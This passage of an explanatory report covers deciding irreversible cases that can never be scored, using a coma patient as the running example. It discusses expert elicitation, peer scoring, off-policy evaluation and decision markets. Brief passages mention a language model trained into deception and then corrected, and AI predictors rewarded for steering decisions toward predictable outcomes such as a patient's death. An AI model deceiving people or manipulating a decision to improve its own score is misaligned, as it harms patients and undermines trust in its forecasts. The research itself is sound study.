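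Earp and colleagues (2026) report that the bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest combining the two approaches by having a predictor draft a directive while the person is still well and can correct it. This is the most promising use of the technology for a decision that will never be scored, because the program gets feedback from the one person entitled to give it, and the finished directive is that person's own statement. The person still cannot know what the impaired state would be like, but a good draft could prompt them to consider situations they would not have thought to mention.

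As of late 2026, no hospital is known to use a patient preference predictor in real treatment decisions. Earp and colleagues wrote in April that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed P4 prototype. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes work to extend an early prototype into a proof of concept and cites the 86.7 percent agreement from ACPAgent. Researchers in Zurich have studied predictors for patients with severe brain injuries, and DIZH, the Zurich universities' digitalisation initiative, reports that significant ethical and practical challenges remain before routine use. A hospital treating the coma patient today would look for a directive and then ask the family.

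## Collecting expert judgements that cannot be checked

A patient may have written that they would accept treatment for a 20 percent chance of recovery, but somebody still has to judge whether the chance is that high. In the running case, the patient rates the impaired state at −40. If the probability of recovery is *p*, continuing treatment is worth

*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × (−40) = 140*p* − 40

which is above 0 when *p* is above about 0.29. A specialist who estimates 20 percent is in effect recommending withdrawal, and one who estimates 35 percent is recommending treatment. If treatment stops, nobody will find out who was right.

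A builder who can't check experts' answers can still control how the experts reach them, test the experts on questions whose answers can be checked, and compare their reports.

### What a structured protocol guards against

Experts who meet and talk without a structure tend to drift towards the views of whoever speaks first or holds the most senior post. Structured protocols let them exchange evidence with less social pressure. In Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss their differences, then answer alone again. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), experts also begin alone, but a facilitator then helps them agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe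 after hearing the discussion.

Most elicitations use some version of these steps:

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Choose experts with different training and record their conflicts of interest | A panel whose members all learned the same mistake |
| Write questions that a measurement could answer in principle | Experts answering different questions without noticing |
| Practise on questions with known answers | Ranges that are far too narrow |
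| Have each expert answer privately | Copying the most senior person |
| Ask for low and high values before the best guess | Clinging to the first number that comes to mind |
| Let experts compare reasons | Evidence that only one of them knows |
| Have each expert answer privately again | Pressure to agree |
| Combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance | An organiser who favours convenient answers |

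The question needs careful wording. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses asking forecasters how many people will die in an epidemic if a government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. Forecasters who expect governments to require masks mainly when an epidemic is bad may predict more deaths with the requirement, even if they believe it saves lives. (Markets used to choose between actions have the same problem.) Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to suppose that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same.

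Questions about coma patients can go wrong in the same way. If the organiser asks experts "What share of patients recover when doctors continue treatment?", they may answer about the patients whom doctors choose to keep treating, who mostly have better prospects. The organiser should instead ask what would happen to a particular patient if treatment continued.

Experts usually give a range as well as a best guess, often as percentiles. A 5th percentile of 8 means the expert sees a 5 percent chance that the true value is below 8. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that percentiles work poorly for small counts. An expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased can set the 5th percentile no lower than zero, but even zero formally implies a 5 percent chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Larger counts mostly avoid this problem,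 as when experts are asked how many of 1,000 similar patients would recover.

The method used to combine experts' answers also affects the result. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is equally sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) use this example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* to argue for averaging the experts' probabilities instead, so that both ranges remain possible. In one study they describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533. Combining their full distributions gave a middle estimate close to the true number, 200.

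No protocol can remove an error that the whole panel shares, such as the low estimates of specialists who all trained in hospitals that stop treatment early.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, now called the *classical model*, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question and for every question the organisers actually want answered.

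These percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true value falls in the two outer intervals on 5 percent of questions each, and in the two inner ones on 45 percent each. To measure how far an expert departs from this over *N* questions, calculate

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

where *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, *p* is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up the four intervals. The *calibration score* is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. (It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

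Suppose there are ten questions and the shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The calculation is then

20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889) ≈ 0.89

which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The table compares this expert with three others.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
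| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

Expert C's ranges contained only four of the ten true values, when they should have contained nine. Experts A and B differ by a single answer, but B's score is less than half of A's, so ten questions give only a rough measure of calibration.

Expert D gave ranges so wide that nothing fell outside them, and still got a fairly good calibration score. To stop experts from doing well this way, the model multiplies the calibration score by an *information score*, which rewards narrow ranges. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the ranges. Calibration usually affects the product more because it varies much more. If A and C gave equally narrow ranges, A would get more than 400 times C's weight.

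The weights can decide the running case. Suppose one specialist puts the patient's chance of recovery at 10 percent and another at 50 percent. With equal weights the combined chance is 30 percent, and continuing treatment is worth +2. If the first specialist did better on the test questions and gets three times the weight, the combined chance is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2

and continuing is worth −12, as in the original case. The choice flips once the first specialist has about 54 percent of the weight, so even a slight difference in test results would be enough to reverse it.

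### Whether skill on test questions carries over

The evidence for testing experts within their own fields is strong. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the level at which statisticians usually reject the claim that an expert is well calibrated.

They then set the weights using 80 percent of each study's test questions and checked the results on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted combinations were slightly less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but their narrower ranges more than made up for this. Most of the gain came from studies that had one very good expert.

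To test whether some experts had just been lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck alone explained the differences between experts, two or three panels would be expected to have a higher average calibration than 95 percent of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Luck may still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

The weights given to individual experts are less dependable than the method. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Seven experts received all the weight with some sets and none with others. An organiser who used only one set could easily mistake a lucky expert for an excellent one.

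All these results concern questions whose answers eventually became known. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that researchers can rarely test the method on the questions that prompted a study. Cooke and colleagues add that the advantage might not extend to those questions if experts differed for reasons specific to the test.

Novelty makes this problem worse. Hanea and Nane prefer test questions about future events in the same subject as the real question, and treat past facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. In one study they describe, experts judged what a parasite, *Bonamia ostreae*, would do to a species of oyster it had only recently begun to infect. No data existed on this pairing, so the organisers tested the experts on the same parasite in a different oyster and on a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane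 say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. Skill also may not carry over between kinds of task. A couple of studies found that experts who gave better ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together.

When experts are tested before judging a novel case, a bad result probably deserves more attention than a good one. If an expert's ranges miss the true answer six times in ten on familiar questions, we have little reason to trust their ranges on an unfamiliar one. An expert who does well may know the limits of their own knowledge, which would help with any question, or may just know the field. For example, testing experts on the spread of ordinary invasive species before the release of a self-spreading organism could identify the overconfident ones, but it couldn't show that the others understand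 the new organism.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Test questions help to decide which experts to trust, but they don't reward experts for effort on the question that matters. Several mechanisms are meant to reward that effort by comparing each expert's report with other people's.

Paying people for matching answers discourages them from reporting what only they know. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two players who each label a picture of an animal and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is.

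The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted, with a score of

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

plus a separate reward for accurate predictions. (The average is a geometric one.) Suppose 40 percent of specialists answer that a patient would have recovered, and the average prediction was 25 percent. "Yes" then earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and "no" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

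The idea is that people take their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so someone who believes "yes" should expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. The argument also holds when everyone is honest but mistaken. If 90 percent of specialists answer "no" and the group had predicted 80 percent on average, "no" earns 0.12 and "yes" earns −0.69, even if the patient would have recovered.

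*Reciprocal scoring* divides forecasters with good records into two groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. Karger and colleagues recognise that people could agree without doing research. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. They can all answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, their best strategy is to do it too.

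This helps with laziness but not with honest error, because the supporting theory assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average. Suppose the true chance of recovery is 30 percent, but misleading hospital records lead both groups to estimate 15 percent. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, a forecaster who recognizes that the records are misleading and reports 30 loses 15² = 225 points, while one who reports 15 loses none.

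Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Sharing helps when the missing information exists somewhere, but the outcomes of patients whose treatment stopped are not in any article.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters take turns, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the true outcome, and the market pays earlier forecasters for moving the forecast towards that last one. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because they might otherwise gain by misleading the final forecaster.

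Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each forecaster does best by being honest. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody moves the forecast, so nobody earns anything. The proof assumes that forecasters have the same prior beliefs and that their separate pieces of information are independent given the truth.

People who have read the same mistaken study break the independence assumption. If the final forecast is *r*, moving the forecast from *a* to *b* earns

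*r* × ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))

Suppose the true chance of recovery is 30 percent. A forecaster who trusts the study moves the market from 30 to 10 percent, and later forecasters who trust it leave the market there. The first forecaster earns about 0.12, but would have lost about 0.15 on average in a market that paid based on the actual outcome. Anyone who moved the forecast back to 30 percent would lose about 0.12 if the market still closed at 10 percent. This example does not contradict the theorem, but in a small specialist field most people have read the same studies.

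### Evidence from trials

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to compete for prizes for accuracy, compete for prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters" (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments), or enter a prize lottery. In the table, lower scores mean smaller errors.

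| Group | Median error score |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 |

Rewarding people for matching the panel improved their forecasts about as much as rewarding accuracy. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which scored the full ranges rather than just the middle estimates. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the answers of much better forecasters, which they might reasonably treat as a stand-in for the truth. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens when two equally skilled groups predict each other.

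In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect deaths from Covid in the United States. The teams could not communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Some of their judgements match later research, such as their prediction that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would have a small effect. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

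The teams also forecast total deaths, which could later be checked. In August 2020, their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year and about 110,000 for 2021. The country reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 figure was within the forecasters' range, but the 2021 figure was already nearly three times their median. Forecasting totals is a different task from forecasting policy effects, so the teams may have done better on policy effects. Still, these excellent forecasters appear to have erred in the same direction, and nobody could have detected that from the correlation of 0.83.

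Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms that score reports against other reports, and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. One reason is that most are too complicated for participants to understand, so the rewards cannot guide their answers. Many trials of the truth serum avoided explaining it and told people only that honest answers would earn the most. Telling people this does make them more honest, but it would probably work equally well without the mechanism.

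Some of the trials went badly. In one repeated game, players who earned money by matching others' answers soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they ended up less honest than players who received a flat fee. In a study of energy prices, the truth serum gave high scores to forecasts that oil would rise by 11 to 25 percent or by more than 50 percent, but negative scores to forecasts in between.

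Two trials of simpler self-resolving markets gave mixed results. In one, they were as accurate as ordinary markets, although many participants failed a test of whether they understood the rules. In the other, which had 78 participants, they were slightly less accurate than ordinary markets, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Srinivasan and colleagues call for tests of the market design they proposed.

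The best result for *peer betting*, where people bet on how others will answer, is that it increased effort, which matters when research is tedious. In one trial, participants could do extra unpaid work to gather evidence before answering. Those who bet on their peers' answers did more of this work than people on a flat fee, though less than people who bet on the truth itself. Peer scoring also allows immediate payment, which helps with very dangerous decisions because a forecaster has little interest in payment that would arrive only after a catastrophe. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of this kind.

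Lehmann argues that a mechanism for collecting judgements should have to work better than simply asking people, which mostly works well. That standard is hard to meet in the case of the coma patient, because specialists have little reason to lie about a prognosis and rewarding them for agreeing would not correct mistakes they share.

A simpler way to reward care is to check only some of the answers. Lehmann notes that ordinary scoring against the truth still encourages honesty even if an answer only might be checked. An organiser could therefore show specialists 50 patient records, including 20 from patients whose treatment continued, hide what happened next, and pay for accuracy on those 20. Specialists who can't tell which records count have a reason to be careful with all of them. But they may be able to tell, because the patients whose treatment continued probably looked healthier.

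### AI models as experts

An AI model can join a panel as another expert and answer thousands of test questions without tiring. Cooke's method needs questions whose answers the expert doesn't know, so an organiser must use unpublished records or events from after the AI's training. On ordinary historical questions, the AI may look well calibrated because the answers were in its training data.

Training on questions with known answers can improve a model's forecasts. In 2025, researchers trained a small language model this way and tested it on events from May to August of that year. Its accuracy and calibration were competitive with those of much larger models, and its long-range forecasts became more consistent with each other.

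Consistency is useful because anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) asks a model logically related questions and treats its probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the probabilities conflict, a trader can place bets that make money whatever happens, and the size of the guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the probabilities are.

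Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 percent chance of recovery and, when asked separately, a 70 percent chance of not recovering. If the two probabilities are *a* and *b*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)) ≈ 0.013

The trader earns this profit by moving the prices to about 25 and 75 percent. The study counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the model narrowly fails. It would have passed if its second answer had been 75 percent.

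More consistent models in the study also tended to be more accurate once the answers were known, so the consistency check is a reasonable way to screen out poor forecasters. But a model that gives a 2 percent chance of recovery and a 98 percent chance of no recovery passes even if the true chance of recovery is 20 percent. A model that has learned from hospital records to expect death after a poor prognosis could pass every check, because it makes the same mistake in each answer.

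Researchers have also adapted peer scoring to AI models. Lehmann describes a mechanism in which one person predicts a second person's report, then predicts it again after seeing a third person's report. The third person earns more if their report improves the prediction. In 2026 Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen used a related method to train a language model that earlier training had made deceptive. Rewards calculated by a far smaller model restored most of its truthfulness. The result is promising for systems that know the truth and misreport it. The coma patient raises a different problem, because the models may not know what would have happened.

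In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose settling a question by the evidence people submit instead of by the last forecast. An AI model checks each item, and participants can stake money to dispute its judgement. Once enough evidence has arrived, the market picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers that have more supporting evidence. Their main example is the question of which of two language models is better at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with an answer. Other people can inspect this evidence, so mistakes are easier to find than in a bare probability. For the coma patient, however, people might submit hundreds of genuine records of deaths after withdrawal, and the market would count them all as evidence that patients like this one do not recover.

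A panel of AI models is especially likely to share errors, since many models learn from similar text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported the same year that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, so asking another model to settle disagreements may not help much.

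Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. If *M* experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Twenty models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more models could never raise this to more than 2.

Human experts' judgements can be strongly correlated too, but an organiser can choose experts with different experience. For the coma patient, a specialist from a hospital that usually continues treatment when the prognosis is poor would probably add more to the panel than a twenty-first model.

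## Evaluating an action that nobody has tried

A panel of specialists can estimate what continued treatment would do for the coma patient. A builder who wants more than their opinion will turn to hospital records of what it did for other patients, but each record shows only the result of the option that was chosen. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai et al., 2025) calls estimating the missing results the fundamental challenge of causal inference.

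*Counterfactual evaluation* uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under different ones. Machine-learning researchers usually call it off-policy evaluation, where a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each kind of case. It is attractive for irreversible decisions because a builder can discover that a policy is bad before anyone follows it.

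### Reweighting past cases

Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, gives the standard inverse-propensity formula, which estimates the average result of a new policy as

(1/*n*) × Σ *r* × π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)

Here Σ sums over all *n* past cases. In each case, *x* is what the decision-maker knew, *a* is the action they took, and *r* is the score of the result. The *propensity* π₀(*a* | *x*) is the probability that past decision-makers took that action in such a case, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the new policy would take it.

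Dividing by the propensity, the probability that people chose the action, gives rare choices more weight so that they also represent similar cases where people chose something else. If doctors gave a drug to one in ten similar patients, each patient who received it counts as ten.

The formula is right on average if three assumptions hold. *Consistency* means that an action's name refers to the same thing in the records and under the new policy. It fails if "continuing treatment" meant three days of it in the records but would mean three weeks under the new policy. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among cases with the same recorded information, past choices were unrelated to how well each action would have worked. It fails if doctors stopped treating patients who looked worse in ways nobody wrote down. *Overlap* means that whenever the new policy might take an action, past decision-makers sometimes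 took that action in similar cases.

Suppose a computer chose between actions A and B at random in 1,000 past cases, and somebody scored each result from 0 to 1. The computer took B 10 percent of the time, and those 100 cases averaged 0.7. Under a policy that always takes B, each of them gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the other cases get a weight of 0, so the estimate is

(1/1,000) × 100 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.7

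Now suppose a policy takes B in 80 percent of cases and C, an action nobody has ever taken, in the other 20 percent. Each B case now gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the formula gives 0.56. This is misleading because it treats C as if it always scored 0. If the records had listed harm instead, defined as 1 minus the original score, the formula would give an average harm of 0.24. That corresponds to 0.76 on the original scale, as if C always scored 1.

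From the records, we can conclude only that this policy is worth between 0.56 and 0.76. A policy that always takes C could be worth anything from 0 to 1, which we already knew without the records.

Overlap often fails for good reasons. Tamano gives the example of clinical guidelines that rule out certain treatments for certain patients. A developer can use a model to predict the missing results, and the popular *doubly robust* method combines such predictions with reweighting. This produces an estimate for C, but any error the model makes about C carries over into the estimate because there are no C cases to correct it.

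Tamano's own method uses older information about each case. Doctors may never give a drug to patients whose kidneys are failing today, but yesterday some of those patients may have looked just like patients who did get it. Weights based on yesterday's condition can restore overlap. The method requires that the model's errors don't depend on today's condition once we know yesterday's condition and the action. It doesn't help with an action that nobody has ever taken.

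### Missing actions and missing results

A lack of overlap is a different problem from a lack of scores. Suppose the computer had taken B in half of the 1,000 cases but nobody had recorded the results. Overlap would be excellent for B, but the formula would have no *r* to add up.

When some scores are missing, we can only narrow the average to a range, as with a policy that has been only partly tried. If somebody recorded results for only 60 of the 100 B cases, and these averaged 0.7, the average for all 100 could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.82. The 60 may not be typical, since people may have recorded the results they were proud of.

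| | Results recorded | Results not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Action sometimes taken in similar cases | Reweight the records | Start recording results |
| Action never taken in similar cases | Try the action, or make an assumption about it | Try the action and record what happens |

The coma patient's case has both problems. Overlap is weak for estimating the chance of recovery, and scores for *w*, the value of the impaired state, are missing if survivors cannot rate it. A hospital that continued treatment more often would learn more about recovery but might learn nothing about *w*.

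### What narrows the range

When results lie between 0 and 1, the width of the range is the share of cases without overlap. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) calls this width an *identification gap* and separates it from sampling error. More records of the same kind reduce only the sampling error. If every result is either 0 or 1, the standard error of B's average is about 0.05 with 100 B cases and 0.005 with 10,000, but the range from 0.56 to 0.76 would still be 0.2 wide with a billion B cases.

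A range can be enough to settle a question. Suppose a treatment raises the average score by 0.3 among the 90 percent of patients who sometimes receive it. The other 10 percent never receive it and average 0.5 without it, so treating them could raise or lower their average by up to 0.5. Treating everyone would then change the overall average by

0.9 × 0.3 ± 0.1 × 0.5, or between +0.22 and +0.32

The treatment is good on average even if it is terrible for the untried group. Researchers more often drop the patients without overlap and report the effect on the rest, but Susmann and colleagues object that this no longer answers the original question.

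To narrow the range further, a builder has to assume something about cases outside the records. One such assumption is *smoothness*, meaning that similar actions in similar cases have similar average results. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) starts from the nearest case that the data cover and allows the result to change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance.

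Suppose B is a dose of 10 units and C is a dose of 14. If the average score can change by at most 0.05 per unit, C's average must be within 0.2 of B's 0.7, so between 0.5 and 0.9. A causal model would instead narrow the range by predicting C's result from how the treatment works. For the table, we assume a model that predicts 0.6 with an error of at most 0.1.

| What we assume about C | Always C | B in 80 percent of cases, C in 20 percent |
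|---|---|---|
| Only that results lie between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| The same, with 100 times as many records | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| The average changes by at most 0.1 per unit of dose | 0.3 to 1 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| The average changes by at most 0.05 per unit of dose | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| A causal model predicts 0.6, give or take 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.66 to 0.70 |

Always choosing B is worth 0.7, so only the last row is enough to settle whether C is better than B. In that row, C is no better, but this result depends on the causal model and on the limit we put on its error.

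Flexible machine-learning models don't avoid this dependence. Koo and colleagues point out that flexible regression can't make up for a lack of information in regions where the data provide little. They reanalysed the effect of pesticide mixtures on high blood pressure in mothers. Some exposures appeared protective under methods that assumed overlap, but those findings no longer held when results were allowed to vary modestly outside the region the data covered well.

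The smoothness assumption also needs a sensible measure of distance. Doses and lengths of treatment have one. Stopping life support and continuing it don't differ by degree, so the assumption could help us compare similar patients but not these two actions.

Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, works out the causal-model approach for *digital twins*, programs that simulate how one patient's health would develop under different treatments. The example is weight-loss drugs. Patients who lose a lot of weight early and have no side effects almost never stop at six months, so the records barely show what stopping would do to them. A twin answers anyway, and its answer looks just like one that rests on data. (The simulated outcomes shown to raters in RLHS raise the same difficulty.)

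Cao's twin combines equations for energy balance with a learned correction. The equations link the treatments, because a patient's weight before and during treatment is evidence about what would happen afterwards. If the equations are exactly right and the data determine their constants, the range for the untried choice shrinks to a single value. As the builder allows larger errors in the equations, the range widens until it covers every possible result. The builder can therefore report how wrong the equations would have to be before the recommendation changed.

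In simulations where the true result was known, the data rejected the exact equations every time. Cao's ranges contained the true result at every error size that the data did not reject, while an extrapolation that ignored the equations was off by half a percentage point of weight loss. When doctors begin to stop the drug in new kinds of patients, researchers can also compare the twin's earlier predictions with what happens to learn how much error to allow. Nobody can do this before the first release of a self-spreading organism, even with good equations fitted to caged populations.

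A builder can also make an assumption about the people who made past decisions. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients like the one in the running case. Doctors continued treatment for 60, of whom 12 recovered, and withdrew it from the other 40. If the two groups had equally good prospects, the chance of recovery is 20 percent. If we assume nothing about the 40, the chance is between 12 percent (if none of them would have recovered) and 52 percent (if all of them would have). Continuing is then worth between −23.2 and +32.8, so the records don't show whether to continue.

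If we assume that the 40 had prospects no better than the other patients', the chance for the whole group falls to between 12 and 20 percent. Continuing becomes worthwhile only at 29 percent, so withdrawal is the better choice. The assumption may well be reasonable, but making it means trusting the judgement of the doctors whose decisions we set out to evaluate.

### Paying forecasters when the forecast decides

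If the records leave too wide a range, an organiser might pay people to forecast the result of each action, then take the one with the best forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* for this purpose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes how they work. Traders forecast what would happen under each action, the organiser chooses one, and the market pays traders according to what happens.

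Nobody can check forecasts about the actions the organiser rejects, which gives forecasters a reason to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) presents an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In medical terms, suppose a forecaster knows that one treatment gives a 50 percent chance of recovery and another gives 25 percent. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happens, so scores closer to 0 are better.

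An honest forecaster gets the better treatment chosen and expects a score of ln 0.5 = −0.69. Suppose the forecaster instead claims that the better treatment has only a 20 percent chance. The organiser picks the other one, and the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56

The lie pays because the result of the worse treatment is easier to predict.

This property is alarming for decisions about life support. If treatment stops, the patient dies, and a forecaster who predicts this gets a perfect score of 0. Suppose the true chance of recovery with treatment is 50 percent, so that continuing is worth +30. A forecaster who reports 50 percent scores −0.69, but one who claims 20 percent gets the treatment withdrawn and scores 0. Hudson makes the same point about AI systems trained to predict accurately, writing that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

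Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the organiser always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike removes a single forecaster's incentive to lie. The known remedy is to choose partly at random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a theorem by Yiling Chen and colleagues that a decision market strictly rewards honesty if and only if every action has some chance of being taken. The organiser divides each payment by the probability of the chosen action, so payments are larger when an unlikely action is chosen. This is the inverse-propensity correction again, and it needs overlap for the same reason.

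In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer describe the drawbacks of randomising. The organiser must sometimes take an action that is forecast to be worse. Doing this less often makes payments more erratic and increases the organiser's worst-case loss.

Suppose a hospital follows the forecasts 99 percent of the time. For patients whose continued treatment is worth +30, a 1 percent chance of withdrawal lowers the average value by only 0.3. But among 1,000 such patients, about ten would lose their treatment at random. The hospital could reduce the chance to one in a million, but it would then have to multiply the payments for that rare case by a million. Forecasters must also believe that the hospital would go through with the withdrawal. Hudson notes that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and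 they should not try to when the action is releasing a self-spreading organism.

Hudson's alternative is to make at least two forecasters compete, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Each then gains only by being more accurate than the rival about the action taken. Steering the organiser towards a predictable action helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. This is a neat solution to deliberate manipulation, but the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which nobody does in a novel case. Two forecasters could make the same mistake about continued treatment and also agree about withdrawal. If treatment were then withdrawn, the result would never correct their mistake.

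Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against a proxy, such as independent evidence that the organiser already holds. Payment then doesn't depend on the decision, so the organiser doesn't need to randomise. But the proxy has to carry real information about how good each action is. The method shares this weakness with self-resolving markets, because forecasters do well by predicting the evidence even if it misleads.

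An organiser could instead let one expert recommend an action and pay them a share of the value it produces, so that the expert wants the best action too. But according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2020 that such a scheme can elicit an honest report only of the recommended action's expected value, so the organiser learns nothing reliable about the alternatives. Somebody must also score the result, which for the coma patient requires knowing *w*.

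### Testing a decision-maker against an adviser

Perhaps we can choose whether to take an untried action by knowing whose judgment to trust. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies whether an outsider can tell which of two people knows more when only one of them decides. In the main example, a government acts in each period and the public sees the result, but nobody sees what would have happened under the opposition's advice. The same question arises when a doctor decides and an AI system advises.

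One of the two people knows everything the other knows, plus something useful. The outsider uses a *scoring test*, which gives each period a number based on the decision, the advice and the result, then picks a winner from the long-run average. Babichenko assumes both people care only about winning.

If the decision-maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, one scoring test always identifies which of them is better informed. With two actions, the decision-maker gains the value of the result when their choices match and loses it when they differ. The decision-maker tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid being matched. To avoid losing, the decision-maker has to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the two actions' values. Someone who doesn't know which action is better gets these probabilities wrong, and a better-informed adviser can exploit this.

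The test makes the decisions themselves worse. Suppose everyone knows that one action is worth 9 and the other 1. The decision-maker has more to lose from a mismatch on the valuable action, so takes that action only 10 percent of the time. The public gets 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 on average, when it could have had 9.

When there are two possible actions, tossing a coin achieves half of the welfare that good decisions would bring. Babichenko proves that in this case no scoring test can both identify the better-informed person and guarantee more than half.

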